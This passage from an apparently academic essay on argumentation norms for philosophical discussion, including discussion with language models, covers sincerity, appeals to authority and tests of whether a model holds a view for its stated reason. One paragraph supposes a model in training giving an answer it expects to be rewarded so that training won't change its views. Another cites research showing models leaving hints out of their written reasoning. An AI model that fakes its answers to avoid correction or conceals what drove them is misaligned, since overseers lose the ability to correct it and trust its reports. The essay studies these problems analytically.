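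Sometimes an institution changes the rule itself. *Reasonableness in context* accepts this only when the change makes up for a higher-order condition that the parties don't meet. Doctors should ideally set out the treatment options and the evidence for and against each, even if the patient hasn't questioned anything. This goes beyond the ordinary duty to defend a standpoint when asked, but it helps the discussion because most patients don't know enough to ask the right questions. A time limit on legal appeals gives the winner security, which is a good legal reason for having it. But it does nothing to test the winner's case, so it remains unreasonable by the standards of a critical discussion.

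Van Eemeren and Garssen leave much of the work of specifying criteria for particular settings to future research. A specification for philosophical discussion would have to settle at least the following.

| Question | A possible answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views does a speaker answer for? | Only the speaker's own, so a Kantian needn't defend everything Kant wrote | Criterion for the Standpoint Rule |
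| When is a speaker's honesty relevant? | When a premise rests on the speaker's word, as with a report of an experience | Criterion for the Freedom Rule |
| What can an authority support? | Claims about what a text says or a science has found, but not the claim that lying is wrong | Criterion for the Argument Scheme Rule |
| May a critic reject an imaginary case because it could never happen? | Yes, if the critic explains why that matters to the argument | Criterion for the Argument Scheme Rule |
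| May someone who failed to defend a standpoint put it forward again? | Yes, with a new argument | The Freedom Rule itself |
| Must a party mention objections to its own view? | Yes, if it knows far more about the subject than the other party | The Obligation to Defend Rule itself |

Philosophers would dispute some of these answers. Those who think there are moral experts will want to let appeals to authority support more conclusions, and those who distrust thought experiments may want to reject the machine on Mars example without further explanation. The parties could choose different answers before they start, as long as the checker knows which.

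The last two rows need the most justification because they change rules. The duty to mention objections passes the test in *Reasonableness in context*, since a language model that has absorbed the literature on free will is in roughly the same position toward many of its users as a doctor is toward a patient. It would also partly solve the problem about hiccups, because the user would hear the serious objection even if they hadn't thought of it. The limit on repeating a failed standpoint is harder to defend. Its main purpose is to save time, and a standpoint that failed against one critic because its defender lacked a clever reply may be worth defending again. An organiser could leave that rule unchanged and allow the other party to decline a repeat discussion.

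Settling the criteria in advance would remove some disagreements between checkers, but cases would still fall along the same continuum. Two checkers who both know that experience is relevant only to some claims could still disagree about Ruth's remark on pregnancy.

### Saying what one does not think

The rules apply to what people say, and in philosophy this is often an advantage. A teacher who doesn't believe in God can defend the argument from design without committing a fallacy, and the students can judge the argument without asking what the teacher believes.

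Phillips nevertheless lists sincerity among the commitments that a productive argument requires. To show why, Phillips gives the example of a mother who tells her son to eat his vegetables because they stop his hair from falling out. She doesn't believe this and doesn't think it ought to convince him, but hopes it will. Phillips allows people to argue from premises they reject if they are open about it. The teacher could tell the class that the hour was an exercise without losing anything, but the mother's argument depends on her son not knowing what she thinks.

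Gascón points out that van Eemeren and Grootendorst include honesty among their general principles for communication, and that one of their rules for the use of language forbids insincere speech acts. He also notes that requiring sincerity may conflict with externalization, which does little to help a referee detect insincerity.

Insincerity does the most harm when a listener has to rely on the speaker's word. Philosophers often support a premise by saying that it seems true to them, such as the premise that the traveller who steps into the machine would die. If someone reports an intuition they don't have, nobody can correct it by checking the argument. Concessions raise a similar problem. If B says that A's argument changed its mind, an observer may take this as slight evidence that the argument is good, but it is no evidence if B gave way for another reason.

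Language models can give answers that contradict their own reasoning, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did when it gave in about traffic lights. The same could happen in philosophy. Suppose a model in training is asked whether moral truths depend on anyone's attitudes. Its reasoning supports "no", but it expects its trainers to reward "yes" and gives that answer so that training won't change its views.

A referee would record the expected answer as the model's standpoint, and the model could defend it well while following all ten rules. Only someone who read the reasoning would know that the model had favoured a different answer.

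Reading a model's reasoning helps, but that reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. They looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the results show that a model can write out plausible reasoning and omit something that changed its answer.

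Like AI models, people can defend a view with arguments that aren't their reasons for holding it. A philosopher may defend free will with an argument about quantum physics, but believe in it because nobody would otherwise deserve praise. If the only question is whether the physics argument is good, defenders of pragma-dialectics can fairly say that the philosopher's motive doesn't matter and that a critic should answer the argument. But an organiser who wants to know why a model holds a position, or whether it will hold the same one tomorrow, needs more evidence than the transcript.

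One way to test whether a model holds a view for the reason it gives is to change the case so that the reason no longer applies, and see whether the view changes. Suppose a model says that the traveller survives because the copy has the traveller's memories and character. In a separate conversation, the organiser could describe a faulty machine that builds the same body but wipes the memories and alters the character. If the model still says the traveller survives, and gives a new reason, it probably didn't hold its view for the reason it first gave. It might have had both reasons from the start, so the organiser should ask beforehand whether it has any others.

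This test doesn't require reading the model's reasoning or deciding whether the model has beliefs. But it requires a second conversation as well as the transcript, so a rule that parties must give their real reasons can't be a checkable norm. A weaker rule, that a party must label any view it defends for the sake of argument, could be one. The transcript would then show which concessions and reported intuitions the party had offered as its own, but it wouldn't show whether an insincere party had used the wrong label.
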